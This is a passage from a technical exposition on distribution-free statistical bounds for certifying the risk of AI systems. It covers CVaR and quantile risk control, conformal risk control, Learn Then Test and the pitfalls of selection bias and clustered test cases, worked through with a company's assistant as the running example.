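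Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound depends on the largest possible loss, $B$, but not on the smallest. Their published comparison mistakenly said that the bound does not depend on $B$, and that it therefore tends to do better when $B$ is large but rarely reached. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader, Joe Vincent, noticed the problem. The errata also correct an integral that averaged over the wrong end of the distribution. The formula for the bound was right, but a reader who relied on the comparison might have thought that a tester could certify a tail without knowing $B$. The Bahadur–Savage theorem rules that out, since the CVaR is never lower than the expected loss. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which uses both bounds for planning under uncertainty,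 gives their conditions correctly.

### Using a bound on the mean

The company can do better with the tools it already has. For any threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le t + \frac{E[\max(L-t,\,0)]}{1-\beta}.$$

This holds because each loss is at most $t$ plus its excess over $t$, and the excesses in the worst $1-\beta$ of cases cannot add up to more than the excesses in all cases. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that the two sides are equal if $t$ is the quantile at $\beta$.

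The expectation on the right is the mean of a bounded quantity, so Gaffke's method applies to it as long as the tester chooses $t$ before seeing the losses. With $t = 0$, the result is the bound on the expected loss divided by $1-\beta$.

Suppose the company had chosen $t = 0.5$. Only one of its 100 answers exceeds $t$, and it does so by 0.5, the largest excess possible. Gaffke's bound on the mean excess is then 0.5 times Clopper and Pearson's limit for one failure in 100, or $0.5 \times 0.0466 = 0.0233$. The bound on the CVaR is $0.5 + 0.0233/0.05 = 0.966$.

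| 95% bound on the average of the worst 5% | The company's 100 cases | 10,000 cases in the same proportions | 10,000 cases without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown (valid only for continuous losses) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gaffke with $t = 0$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Gaffke with $t = 0.5$ | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| CVaR of the sample | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A threshold of $t = 0.5$ suits the company's assistant but is a poor choice for a system that never fails, because the bound cannot be lower than $t$.

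Most of the difficulty with 100 cases comes from the sample size. After 100 harmless answers, no valid method can certify a failure rate below 2.95%. If failures occurred at that rate, each with a loss of 1, the worst 5% of cases would have an average loss of 0.59, so no valid method can certify a lower CVaR. To certify a CVaR of at most 0.1 at this level, a tester needs at least 598 cases without loss, or 59,915 with the formula of Thomas and Learned-Miller.

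### Quantile Risk Control

The choice of $t$ ties a certificate to one risk. A regulator might later ask for the 90th percentile, or for the average of the worst 10% instead of the worst 5%. Quantile Risk Control, the framework of Snell and colleagues, answers all such questions from a single bound on the whole distribution. It works as follows:

1. Choose heights $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of cases with a loss of at most $L_{(i)}$ is at least $b_i$ for every $i$ at once.
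2. Fill in the rest of the distribution as pessimistically as these heights allow. Between $L_{(i)}$ and $L_{(i+1)}$ the certified share stays at $b_i$. After the largest observed loss it stays at $b_n$, and it reaches 1 only at $B$.
3. Read this staircase as an upper bound on the quantile curve. For $p$ between $b_{i-1}$ and $b_i$, the quantile is at most $L_{(i)}$.
4. Average the staircase with the weights $\psi$ of the chosen risk:

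$$R_\psi \le \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_{(i)}\int_{b_{i-1}}^{b_i}\psi(p)\,dp, \qquad b_0=0,\quad b_{n+1}=1,\quad L_{(n+1)}=B.$$

The tester can choose the heights without knowing the loss distribution, because the true shares are distributed like the sorted uniform random numbers behind Gaffke's method, or are larger if losses tie. Snell and colleagues call the filling-in of step 2 "conservative completion". This step introduces $B$, because $b_n$ is always below 1 and the rest of the tail is placed at $B$.

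If the staircase is correct, the bounds on all such risks are correct at once, so the tester can choose the risk after seeing the losses. With most other methods, choosing it then would invalidate the guarantee.

The bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller is the special case $b_i = \max(0, i/n - \varepsilon)$. Other heights can also satisfy step 1, and the choice matters a great deal for tails.

### The Berk–Jones statistic

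The band's margin is constant, even though sampling error shrinks towards the tail. With 100 cases, the margin of 0.122 is about 2.5 standard deviations at the 50th smallest loss and more than 12 at the largest, where precision matters for a CVaR bound.

Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed a statistic in 1979 that takes this into account. For continuous losses, the true share at or below $L_{(i)}$ has a beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n-i+1$. Berk and Jones's approach is to ask, for each $i$, how improbable it is for the share to be as low as it is, and to take the smallest of these probabilities over all $i$:

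$$M = \min_{1\le i\le n} I_{U_{(i)}}(i,\,n-i+1).$$

Here $U_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, and $I_x(a,b)$ is the probability that a beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ is at most $x$. A computer finds the number $s$ for which $M \ge s$ with probability $1-\delta$. The height $b_i$ is then the $s$ quantile of the $i$th beta distribution, so each height has the same chance $s$ of being too high.

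As a crude version, a tester with 100 cases could divide the 5% equally, giving each height a 0.05% chance of being too high. The certified share at or below the largest loss would be 0.927, compared with 0.878 from the constant-width band, but the share at or below the 50th loss would fall from 0.378 to about a third. The exact calculation gives better heights than this equal split because the heights tend to be too high in the same samples.

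A tester who cares only about the worst cases can also avoid allocating $\delta$ to the mild ones. Snell and colleagues introduced a truncated Berk–Jones statistic, which takes the minimum only over $i \ge k$, where $k$ is the smallest index whose height still reaches $\beta$. Dropping the separate heights for smaller losses allows higher ones in the tail, but leaves only a weak bound below $\beta$.

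Even this does not help the company. To get a bound below 1, it must certify that more than 95% of answers have a loss of at most 0.5, its second largest loss. If the truncated statistic covers the two largest losses, the height at 0.5 is 0.948, just short of the 95% mark. The method then falls back on the largest loss alone, which is already 1. The company reached 0.966 earlier only by committing the whole 5% to a single threshold in advance.

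### Results on photographs

Snell and colleagues tested the methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which software has to detect 80 kinds of object. The software lists every kind whose score exceeds a threshold. The loss falls as the software lists more of the kinds present and rises as it lists more that are absent. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers used 500 photographs to compute bounds for 500 possible thresholds, with $\delta = 0.05$. They then chose the threshold with the lowest bound and measured the actual risk on 1,500 other photographs.

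| Risk | Constant-width band | Berk–Jones | Truncated Berk–Jones | Best method for that risk alone | Actual risk with the tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.142 | 0.088 | | 0.055 (betting) | 0.048 |
| 90th percentile | 0.287 | 0.179 | | 0.166 (one order statistic) | 0.132 |
| Average of the 85th to 95th percentiles | 0.581 | 0.189 | 0.182 | | 0.137 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | | 0.207 |

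The constant-width band works fairly well for the mean but is almost useless for the tail. Because the bounds have to hold at 500 thresholds at once, each is allowed an error probability of only 0.05/500, which makes the margin about 0.096. The tail has probability 0.1, so the band places about 96% of it at the maximum loss.

Snell and colleagues also bounded 50 quantiles in the tail with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and divided $\delta$ among those as well. This raised the margin to about 0.115, wider than the tail itself, and the guarantee was 1.0 for every threshold. The method therefore had no basis for choosing a good threshold, and the worst 10% of losses averaged 0.500.

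For a single risk chosen in advance, a specialised method is usually better. However, the betting bound's lead on the mean may be somewhat overstated. Snell and colleagues combined the bound with a procedure by Bates and colleagues that handles many thresholds by assuming that losses only rise or only fall as the threshold moves, but the loss in this experiment can do both.

The CVaR guarantee of 0.419 is still twice the actual value. Part of the gap comes from testing 500 thresholds, but some remains even when the threshold is fixed. In an experiment on another set of images, the truncated version for a range of quantiles put the staircase too high at one or more points in 4.1% of trials, close to the permitted 5%. The resulting bound on the average of those quantiles was false in only 0.2%. A small error at one point of the staircase rarely makes the bound on the average false, so a method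 that must be correct at every point is more conservative than a bound on the average requires.

In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023) reduced some of this waste by searching numerically for the staircase heights that give the lowest bound on a chosen risk. On 100 comments from a test of toxicity detection, with the worst 25% as the tail, Berk–Jones gave a CVaR bound of 0.912, its truncated form 0.864 and the search 0.855. The search improved only slightly on the truncated form's CVaR bound, but it also bounded the expected loss at 0.23, compared with 0.50 for the truncated form. The guarantee assumes heights that do not depend on the calibration losses, so a tester should run the search on separate data.

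### Unequal losses

Deng and colleagues' main aim was to certify how unequally a system's losses fall on different people. One measure of this is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if everyone has the same loss and close to 1 if a few people bear nearly all of it:

$$G = \frac{\int_0^1 2p\,F^{-1}(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp} - 1.$$

Because the expected loss is in the denominator, an upper bound on $G$ needs both a lower and an upper bound on the quantile curve. Deng and colleagues get the lower bound from the heights $b_i$ by symmetry. If $b_i$ is a safe lower limit for the share of cases up to the $i$th smallest loss, then $1-b_{n-i+1}$ is a safe upper limit for the share strictly below it. The two curves also bound the Atkinson index, another measure of income inequality, and differences between groups.

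They say this approach avoids having to compute each side at confidence $1-\delta/2$, but a sample of one case shows a problem with that. The case's true share is a single uniform random number. It is at least 0.05 with probability 95% and at most 0.95 with probability 95%, but both hold with probability only 90%. A tester who wants 95% confidence in a Gini bound should therefore compute each side at 97.5%.

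The method can work well for differences between groups. Deng and colleagues took 100 comments from each of four groups defined by race and gender, and bounded the largest difference between the groups' median losses, using a smoothed median. The bound was 0.909 with the constant-width band, 0.075 with Berk–Jones and 0.016 with the optimised heights. The difference in the samples was almost zero.

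The Gini coefficient is less suitable for rare failures. A system whose loss is 1 in a share $p$ of cases and 0 in the rest has a Gini coefficient of $1-p$. If its developer fixes nine out of ten failures, the coefficient rises, although nobody is worse off. The company's sample has a coefficient of 0.96, mostly because 95 of its answers did no harm.

### Normal approximations in the tail

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, took a different way around the caution of the staircase bounds. They treat the sample CVaR as normally distributed and use

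$$\hat C_\beta + z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \max\big(L_i,\,L_{(\lceil n\beta\rceil)}\big)}{1-\beta}.$$

Statisticians call a weighted sum of order statistics, such as the sample CVaR, an L-statistic. The method applies to other weighted averages of quantiles. Chen and colleagues developed it to limit toxic answers from language models.

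They describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but their theorem establishes the confidence level only as the number of cases grows to infinity. It also assumes a continuous loss distribution. When failures are rare, the method has the same defect as the normal approximation for the mean, since it certifies a CVaR of 0 after any sample without losses.

### Counting where future losses fall

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, sought bounds as tight as these with a guarantee at every sample size. They start from $n$ calibration losses and a batch of $m$ future ones. The sorted calibration losses divide the loss scale into $n+1$ bins. Let $N_0, \dots, N_n$ be the numbers of future losses that fall into each bin. Shi and colleagues proved that every possible list of counts has the same probability:

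$$P(N_0=x_0,\dots,N_n=x_n) = \frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n)!}.$$

All $m+n$ losses come from the same distribution, so every arrangement of calibration and future losses in sorted order is equally likely. Each arrangement corresponds to one list of counts. With two calibration losses and two future ones, for example, there are six lists, each with probability 1/6.

For every possible list, or for a large random selection of them, the method raises each future loss to the top of its bin and computes the risk of the resulting batch. The bound is the $1-\delta$ quantile of these risks.

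Shi and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, recognising objects in MS-COCO and labelling emotions in comments. The loss was the share of true pixels, objects or emotions that the software missed. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 200 calibration cases to choose a setting meant to keep the average of the worst 20% of losses at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence. They then measured this average on 500 test cases. Coverage is the share of trials in which the test average was at most 0.4, and the gap is the mean distance of the test average from 0.4.

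| Task | Gap, truncated Berk–Jones | Gap, occupancy method | Coverage, occupancy method | Coverage, L-statistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.324 | 0.120 | 93.5% | 84.4% |
| Objects | 0.325 | 0.082 | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Emotions | 0.336 | 0.139 | 92.5% | 84.4% |

Truncated Berk–Jones reached 100% coverage on all three tasks, but only by selecting very cautious settings. On the object task, it listed an average of 6.8 items per picture, compared with 3.3 for the occupancy method.

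Shi and colleagues conclude from the 84% that the L-statistic method does not control the risk in small samples. Much of the shortfall, however, comes from the way they measured coverage. The L-statistic method aims to bound the risk over the whole loss distribution, whereas they compared it with the risk in a batch of 500 cases, which has a sampling error of its own. If errors are normally distributed, a bound that is correct for the whole distribution in exactly 90% of trials exceeds the risk of such a batch in only about 86%:

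$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28}{\sqrt{1+200/500}}\right) \approx 0.86.$$

Only about two percentage points of the shortfall are therefore a failure of the method's own guarantee. The false certificates after clean samples are a more serious objection to the method.

The proof of the occupancy method's guarantee has a gap for averages such as the CVaR. It treats all lists of counts as equally likely even after the calibration losses are known, when more future losses are likely to fall in a wide bin than in a narrow one. Suppose there are two calibration losses and two future ones, all uniform between 0 and 1, with the mean as the risk and a confidence level of 50%. Each of the six possible lists gives a mean when the losses are raised to the top of their bins. The proof requires the true list's mean to be among the lowest three with probability at least 50%, but the actual probability is 19/48,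 or 39.6%. The final bound still holds in this example, with probability 62.5%, because raising the losses provides enough slack. For a single quantile the proof is sound, since the order of the lists then depends only on the counts.

The method is meant to certify the risk of a finite batch, such as the next 100 questions that customers send. This can be harder than certifying the risk over the whole distribution, because a small batch may contain unusually many failures by chance. In 10.6% of the possible lists for the company's next 100 questions, the raised losses of the five worst answers all equal 1. Because 10.6% is more than 5%, the bound is 1.

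Shi and colleagues extend the method to the whole distribution by letting the batch grow without limit. The shares of future losses in the bins then become the random weights of Gaffke's method. If the risk is the expected loss, the result is Gaffke's bound, which the theorem of Vlassis and Thomas proves valid. That theorem doesn't cover the same calculation for the CVaR. For the company, the CVaR calculation gives 0.966. Gaffke's method with the threshold of 0.5 gave the same value, and the theorem does cover that case.

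## Choosing a model setting and certifying it on the same data, since 2021

The bounds for the company's assistant assume that the company fixed its system before drawing its 100 questions. Developers rarely work that way. Most systems have an adjustable setting, such as how confident a model must be before it answers, and the obvious way to choose it is to try several values on the sample and keep the one with the best score. That value's score is then biased in its favor, because it may have come first through luck on these particular cases.

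Suppose the company compares 100 versions of its assistant, tests each on its own 100 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. A single version gets a Clopper–Pearson limit below 5% only if it has one failure or none, which has probability 3.7%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 versions does this is

$$1 - (1 - 0.037)^{100} \approx 0.98.$$

If the company publishes the winner's certificate, it will be false 98% of the time instead of at most 5%. In 45% of trials, the winner will have no failures and a certified failure rate of 2.95%. When all versions answer the same questions, their results are correlated, which reduces the bias, but the company can't assume by how much.

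Testing the chosen version on a fresh sample removes the bias but requires more data. If the company used 50 of its questions to choose a version and the other 50 to certify it, it could not certify a failure rate below 5.8%, even if that version never failed. Three methods published since 2021 let a tester choose and certify on the same cases.

### Settings ordered by caution

Suppose the assistant reports its confidence in each answer, and the company hands a question to a human whenever this confidence is below a threshold. A question handed over counts as harmless. At a threshold of 0 the assistant answers everything, as before. Raising the threshold can remove losses but never add any. Suppose the 100 questions give these results:

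| Threshold | Losses of 0.5 | Losses of 1 | Gaffke's bound at 95% | Gaffke's bound at 98.75% | (Sum of losses + $B$)/($n$ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.010 |

The company wants to hand over as few questions as possible while keeping the expected loss at or below 0.05. Bates and colleagues solved this kind of problem with Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets. (The name comes from software that returns a set of possible answers, where a larger set is more cautious.) Their method has three steps:

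1. Fix the target $\alpha$ and the confidence level $1-\delta$.
2. For each setting, compute an upper bound on the expected loss as if it were the only setting.
3. Use the least cautious setting for which this bound, and the bound of every more cautious setting, is below $\alpha$.

Using Gaffke's bound, the company chooses a threshold of 0.7, where the bound is 0.047. It needs no correction for having looked at four thresholds.

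To see why, let $\lambda^*$ be the most cautious setting whose true risk is above $\alpha$. If the company chooses an unsafe setting, that setting is no more cautious than $\lambda^*$, so the bound at $\lambda^*$ must also have been below $\alpha$, and therefore below the true risk there. Since $\lambda^*$ depends on the loss distribution and not on the sample, this bound is for one fixed system, so it fails with probability at most $\delta$.

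Bates and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO, defining the loss as the share of objects in a photograph that the software missed. They set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.1 and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits, each with 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The method kept the risk at the desired level. A conformal method that required the software to list every object in 90% of photographs returned longer lists, because it counted missing one object out of ten as a complete failure.

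They also suggest that bringing the bound to within 10% of the true risk takes about 1,000 calibration cases for a target of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. The last number is far too low for pass-or-fail losses. At a failure rate of 0.001, 10,000 cases contain about ten failures, and Clopper and Pearson's 90% upper limit after ten failures is 0.00154, 54% above the true rate.

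### Settings without a natural order

Many choices have no such order. The company might want to compare several sets of instructions for its assistant, or limit the average loss per question that the assistant answers itself. That average can rise with the threshold. If one of 80 answers has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, a higher threshold that removes 20 of the zero-loss answers raises the average from 0.0125 to 0.0167.

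Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting as a hypothesis that its risk is above $\alpha$. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. The method works as follows:

1. List the settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, compute a p-value from a bound on its expected loss. This is the smallest $\delta$ at which the bound would not exceed $\alpha$.
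3. Certify settings with a procedure that keeps the probability of even one false certificate at or below $\delta$.
4. Use any certified setting.

The simplest procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of settings. With four thresholds, each gets 1.25%, so the company needs a bound below 0.05 at 98.75% confidence to certify a threshold. Only the threshold of 0.9 passes. The correction requires no knowledge of how the settings are related, but it makes each setting harder to certify as the number of settings grows.

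Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the settings. The tester chooses an order in advance, tests each setting at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. If the company starts with the most cautious threshold, it certifies 0.9 and 0.7 and stops at 0.5, but if it starts with the least cautious one, the first test fails and it certifies nothing.

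When this procedure tests a finite list of settings, starting with the most cautious, it gives the same result as the method of Bates and colleagues. Its proof does not assume that losses fall as settings become more cautious, so the procedure is valid even when they do not. But the tester may stop at an unsafe setting and miss a safe one later in the order. To reduce that risk, the tester can start at several places in the order and divide $\delta$ among them, or use separate data to find a good order.

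Because all the certificates hold together with probability $1-\delta$, the tester may choose among the certified settings by any criterion, even one measured on the same cases. The company could choose between the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 by how many customers complained, without weakening the guarantee on expected loss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Their software could either reject a picture as unlike its training data or return a set of possible categories. They had to choose two thresholds, from a grid of about a million combinations, so that the software wrongly rejected at most 5% of ordinary pictures and at most 1% of the sets it returned lacked the right category. A combination was accepted only if it passed a separate test for each of these limits. Using two tests needs no further correction, because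 an unsafe combination exceeds at least one limit and would have to pass that test by luck.

With a million combinations, the Bonferroni correction would leave each with a $\delta$ of about one in ten million. The researchers instead used a procedure that passes the error allowance of each certified combination on to its neighbours. In each of 1,000 random splits, they calibrated on 8,000 pictures and tested on 2,000, with $\delta = 0.1$. A measured risk exceeded its target in 10% of the splits, exactly the permitted share. The true share was probably lower, because sampling error in a test on 2,000 pictures can make a safe combination appear to exceed its target. The chosen thresholds also rejected more than 99% of pictures from a different collection.

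### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control has a simpler rule. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on case $i$ at setting $\lambda$. As in the method of Bates and colleagues, each loss must fall or stay the same as $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. There must also be a setting, such as handing every question to a human, at which no loss exceeds $\alpha$. The rule extends conformal prediction, which returns sets of answers that contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

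At a threshold of 0 the company's losses add up to 3, so the left-hand side is 4/101, or about 0.040. This is below the target of 0.05, and the company can let the assistant answer every question. The first two methods did not allow that. On the same sample, with the same target:

| Method | Chosen threshold |
|---|---|
| Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets | 0.7 |
| Learn Then Test, Bonferroni correction | 0.9 |
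| Learn Then Test, fixed sequence from the most cautious setting | 0.7 |
| Conformal risk control | 0 |

The guarantee behind the last row is that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. To prove it, Angelopoulos and colleagues imagine that the tester also knows the next case's loss at every setting. Let $\lambda'$ be the least cautious setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The unseen loss is at most $B$, so any setting that satisfies the rule also keeps this average at or below $\alpha$. The rule therefore never chooses a setting less cautious than $\lambda'$.

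The cases only have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This is true of all i.i.d. cases and of some dependent ones. Given the $n+1$ cases but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss at $\lambda'$ is the average of all $n+1$ losses, which is at most $\alpha$. The expected loss is no higher at the more cautious setting that the rule chooses.

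The rule is also not overly conservative. If the losses are i.i.d. and nonnegative, and the probability that a case's loss jumps at any given setting is zero, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the expectation in this guarantee is over both the calibration sample and the new case. The guarantee can therefore hold even if a lucky sample leads the company to choose a setting whose expected loss is above 0.05, provided that other samples would have led to lower losses. Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets and Learn Then Test limit the probability of such a sample to $\delta$.

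Snell and Griffiths show how the two kinds of guarantee relate for a single setting. Each random weight in Gaffke's method has a mean of $1/(n+1)$, so the random average has a mean of $(\sum L_i + B)/(n+1)$, which is the conformal figure. The certificate is the 95% quantile of the same random average. For the company, the conformal figure is 0.040 and the certificate is 0.070. Gaffke's method would certify 0.040 only at a confidence level of about 56%.

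An average guarantee at the target of 0.05 implies almost nothing at 95% confidence. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the chosen setting's expected loss reaches $k$ times the target is at most $1/k$. A 95% guarantee requires $k = 20$, which gives a bound of $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, the largest possible loss. Conversely, if a method keeps the expected loss at or below 0.05 in 95% of samples, the expected loss could still average $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0975$ over all samples, nearly twice the target.

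The difference showed when Angelopoulos and colleagues ran conformal risk control on MS-COCO with the same loss, target and sample sizes that Bates and colleagues had used. Over 1,000 splits, the measured risk averaged 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. If these risks were roughly normally distributed, about 47% were above the target of 0.1. Much of the spread comes from testing on only 1,000 photographs, but the mean is so close to the target that the true risk must also have exceeded it in a little under half of the splits.

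The appropriate guarantee depends on how often somebody calibrates. An operator who recalibrates the same software for hundreds of hospitals, and cares about the total harm across them, can reasonably use the guarantee that holds on average over calibrations. A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of customers depends on the result of that one calibration, so a regulator reading its certificate would want the guarantee that holds with high probability.

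### When caution can increase the loss

Without the assumption that losses fall with caution, conformal risk control can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* works through an example with $m$ unsafe settings, each of which fails independently with probability $p$, followed by a last one that never fails. If $q$ is the chance that one unsafe setting looks good enough on the sample, the expected loss is

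$$p\big(1 - (1-q)^m\big).$$

With 100 cases, a target of 0.05 and $p = 0.1$, an unsafe setting looks good enough if it has at most four failures, which happens with probability $q$ = 2.4%. The expected loss is 0.021 with ten unsafe settings, well within the target, but rises to 0.091 with 100, which exceeds it. This is the same selection bias as in the comparison of 100 versions.

A tester can restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a setting with its largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. These new losses never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. But if the original losses rise sharply at some cautious setting, the replacement makes nearly every setting look bad.

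The alternative is to accept some excess over the target and calculate how large it can be. For losses between 0 and $B$, i.i.d. cases and a last setting whose expected loss is at most $\alpha$, the paper proves that the rule's expected loss is at most $\alpha$ plus

$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

where $m$ is now the total number of settings.

| Cases | Excess with 100 settings | Excess with 200 settings |
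|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |

$D$ grows slowly with the number of settings but is large for small samples. A tester who wants to meet the original target subtracts $D$ from it before applying the rule, and needs a last setting that meets the reduced target. For a target of 0.05 and 100 settings, this is impossible with 1,000 cases, while 10,000 cases give a reduced target of 0.032. The paper also proves that the excess is of order $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ for some distributions, so no better analysis of the rule could remove it.

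The average guarantee loses most of its appeal when it needs a margin of 0.056. For 100 settings and 1,000 cases, Learn Then Test with Hoeffding's inequality and a Bonferroni correction would need a slightly larger margin, 0.062, to limit the probability of an unsafe choice to 5%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees from the stability of the rule that selects the setting. This rule is applied to $n$ cases, and a reference rule is applied to those cases and the new one. If the reference rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha - \beta$, and the first rule's expected loss is at most $\beta$ higher, then the first rule meets the target $\alpha$. When losses fall as the setting becomes more cautious, conformal risk control has $\beta = 0$, which gives its usual guarantee.

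For arbitrary losses on a grid, Angelopoulos gets an excess that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, his formula gives 0.075, so the other paper's bound is tighter here. The excess in his approach shrinks faster, as $1/n$, when the loss changes smoothly with the setting and the average loss crosses the target steeply, without coming close to it again at more cautious settings.

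He also treats a model that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, where the target is the error rate among the answered cases. Let $K$ be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking of cases by confidence when one case drops out of the sample. The excess in the loss he defines is at most

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

If the model's confidence ranks its answers well, $K$ is small. But the tester doesn't know $E[K]$, and Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. His corollary on the error rate among answered cases also fails to divide the excess by the share of cases the model answers. This division is needed because the loss averages over all cases, including those the model declines. If the model answers half of its cases, the excess is twice what the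 corollary states.

### Using the rest of the budget

When losses do fall with caution, conformal risk control often keeps the expected loss below its target, and a tester can use the difference to choose a less cautious setting. One source of slack is the constant $B$. The rule assumes that the unseen case has the largest possible loss at every setting, although a cautious setting may rule out such a loss. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, start from a version by Yeh and colleagues that replaces $B$ with $U(\lambda)$, a bound on the loss of any case at setting $\lambda$:

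$$\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda) + U(\lambda) \le (n+1)\alpha.$$

Since $U(\lambda)$ is never above $B$, this version never chooses a more cautious setting than the original. It wouldn't help the company's assistant, which could still do the worst possible damage at any threshold that lets a question through.

Bai and Ramdas then found that some slack remains after this replacement. In any set of $n+1$ cases, each case can be held out in turn as the new one, with the rule applied to the other $n$. The guarantee holds for all exchangeable cases exactly when the $n+1$ losses on the held-out cases never add up to more than $(n+1)\alpha$. The total is often smaller, so Bai and Ramdas divide the unused part equally among the cases and make the rule less cautious until it has used its share. The tester doesn't know the new case, so the choice has to stay within this share for every possible new case.

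Their smallest example has two calibration cases, a target of 0.5 and settings $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Cases of type H have a loss of $1-\lambda$, and cases of type L have half that. If both calibration cases are of type L, the original rule chooses $\lambda = 0.5$, and the version with $U(\lambda) = 1-\lambda$ chooses 0.25. If the new case is then of type H, the three held-out losses are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3. Their sum is 1.35, and the limit is 1.5, so each loss can rise by 0.05 and $\lambda$ can fall to 0.20. The limit on $\lambda$ is looser if the new case is of type L, so the new setting is 0.20. Repeating the calculation brings $\lambda$ down towards 0.125.

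The method was tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories that form 20 groups of five. For each picture, the software named a category, a group, or "any of the 100", and the loss depended on how far up this hierarchy one had to go to include the right category. The results are averages over 300 random splits, with 50 calibration pictures in each.

| Rule for the level of detail | Target | Method | Measured risk | Average number of categories |
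|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all pictures | 2% | Original | 0.04% | 99.5 |
| Same for all pictures | 2% | With $U(\lambda)$ | 1.96% | 78.0 |
| Depends on confidence | 15% | Original, or with $U(\lambda)$ | 14.21% | 10.8 |
| Depends on confidence | 15% | After 500 rounds | 14.95% | 8.9 |

With 50 cases, the constant $B/(n+1)$ is 1/51, or 1.96%, which is nearly the whole target of 2%. Replacing this constant made a large difference when the same level of detail applied to every picture, and further rounds added nothing. When the level depended on confidence, $U(\lambda)$ equaled $B$ at every setting that mattered, so all the improvement came from the repeated rounds. The first 50 rounds achieved at least 95% of the total gain in every test.

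The improvement makes the software more useful by raising the expected loss towards the target. A tester who relied on the gap between them as an informal safety margin would lose it. The method also requires the tester to know the loss of every possible new case at every setting. That is feasible for a picture with 100 possible labels, but much harder for an assistant whose customers can ask anything.

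## When test cases do not represent deployment

The guarantees so far, for both a fixed system and a chosen setting, assume that test cases are drawn independently from the conditions of use. This assumption can fail because the cases depend on one another, because the tester keeps adding cases until the result looks good, or because cases in deployment differ from those in the test. The tester can account for the first two problems by changing the calculation. The third is harder to correct because it requires information that the test sample does not contain.

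### Many answers to the same question

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the company might draw 100 questions and have its assistant answer each one 20 times. The 2,000 scored answers would come from only 100 independently drawn questions. Suppose 1% of questions always cause a failure and the rest never do. A sample of 100 questions misses all the bad ones with probability 37%. If that happened, and the company entered 2,000 cases with no failures into Clopper and Pearson's formula, it would certify a failure rate of at most 0.15%. Its certificate would therefore be false at least 37% of the time instead of at most 5%.

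The repair is to average the losses within each question and certify with $n = 100$. If the company draws the questions independently, the 100 averages are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and $B$, however strongly the answers to one question resemble each other. Gaffke's bound therefore applies to them. With a loss of 1 for each failure, the 95% bounds are:

| Failures among 2,000 answers | Treated as 2,000 cases (not valid) | Averaged by question, $n = 100$ |
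|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
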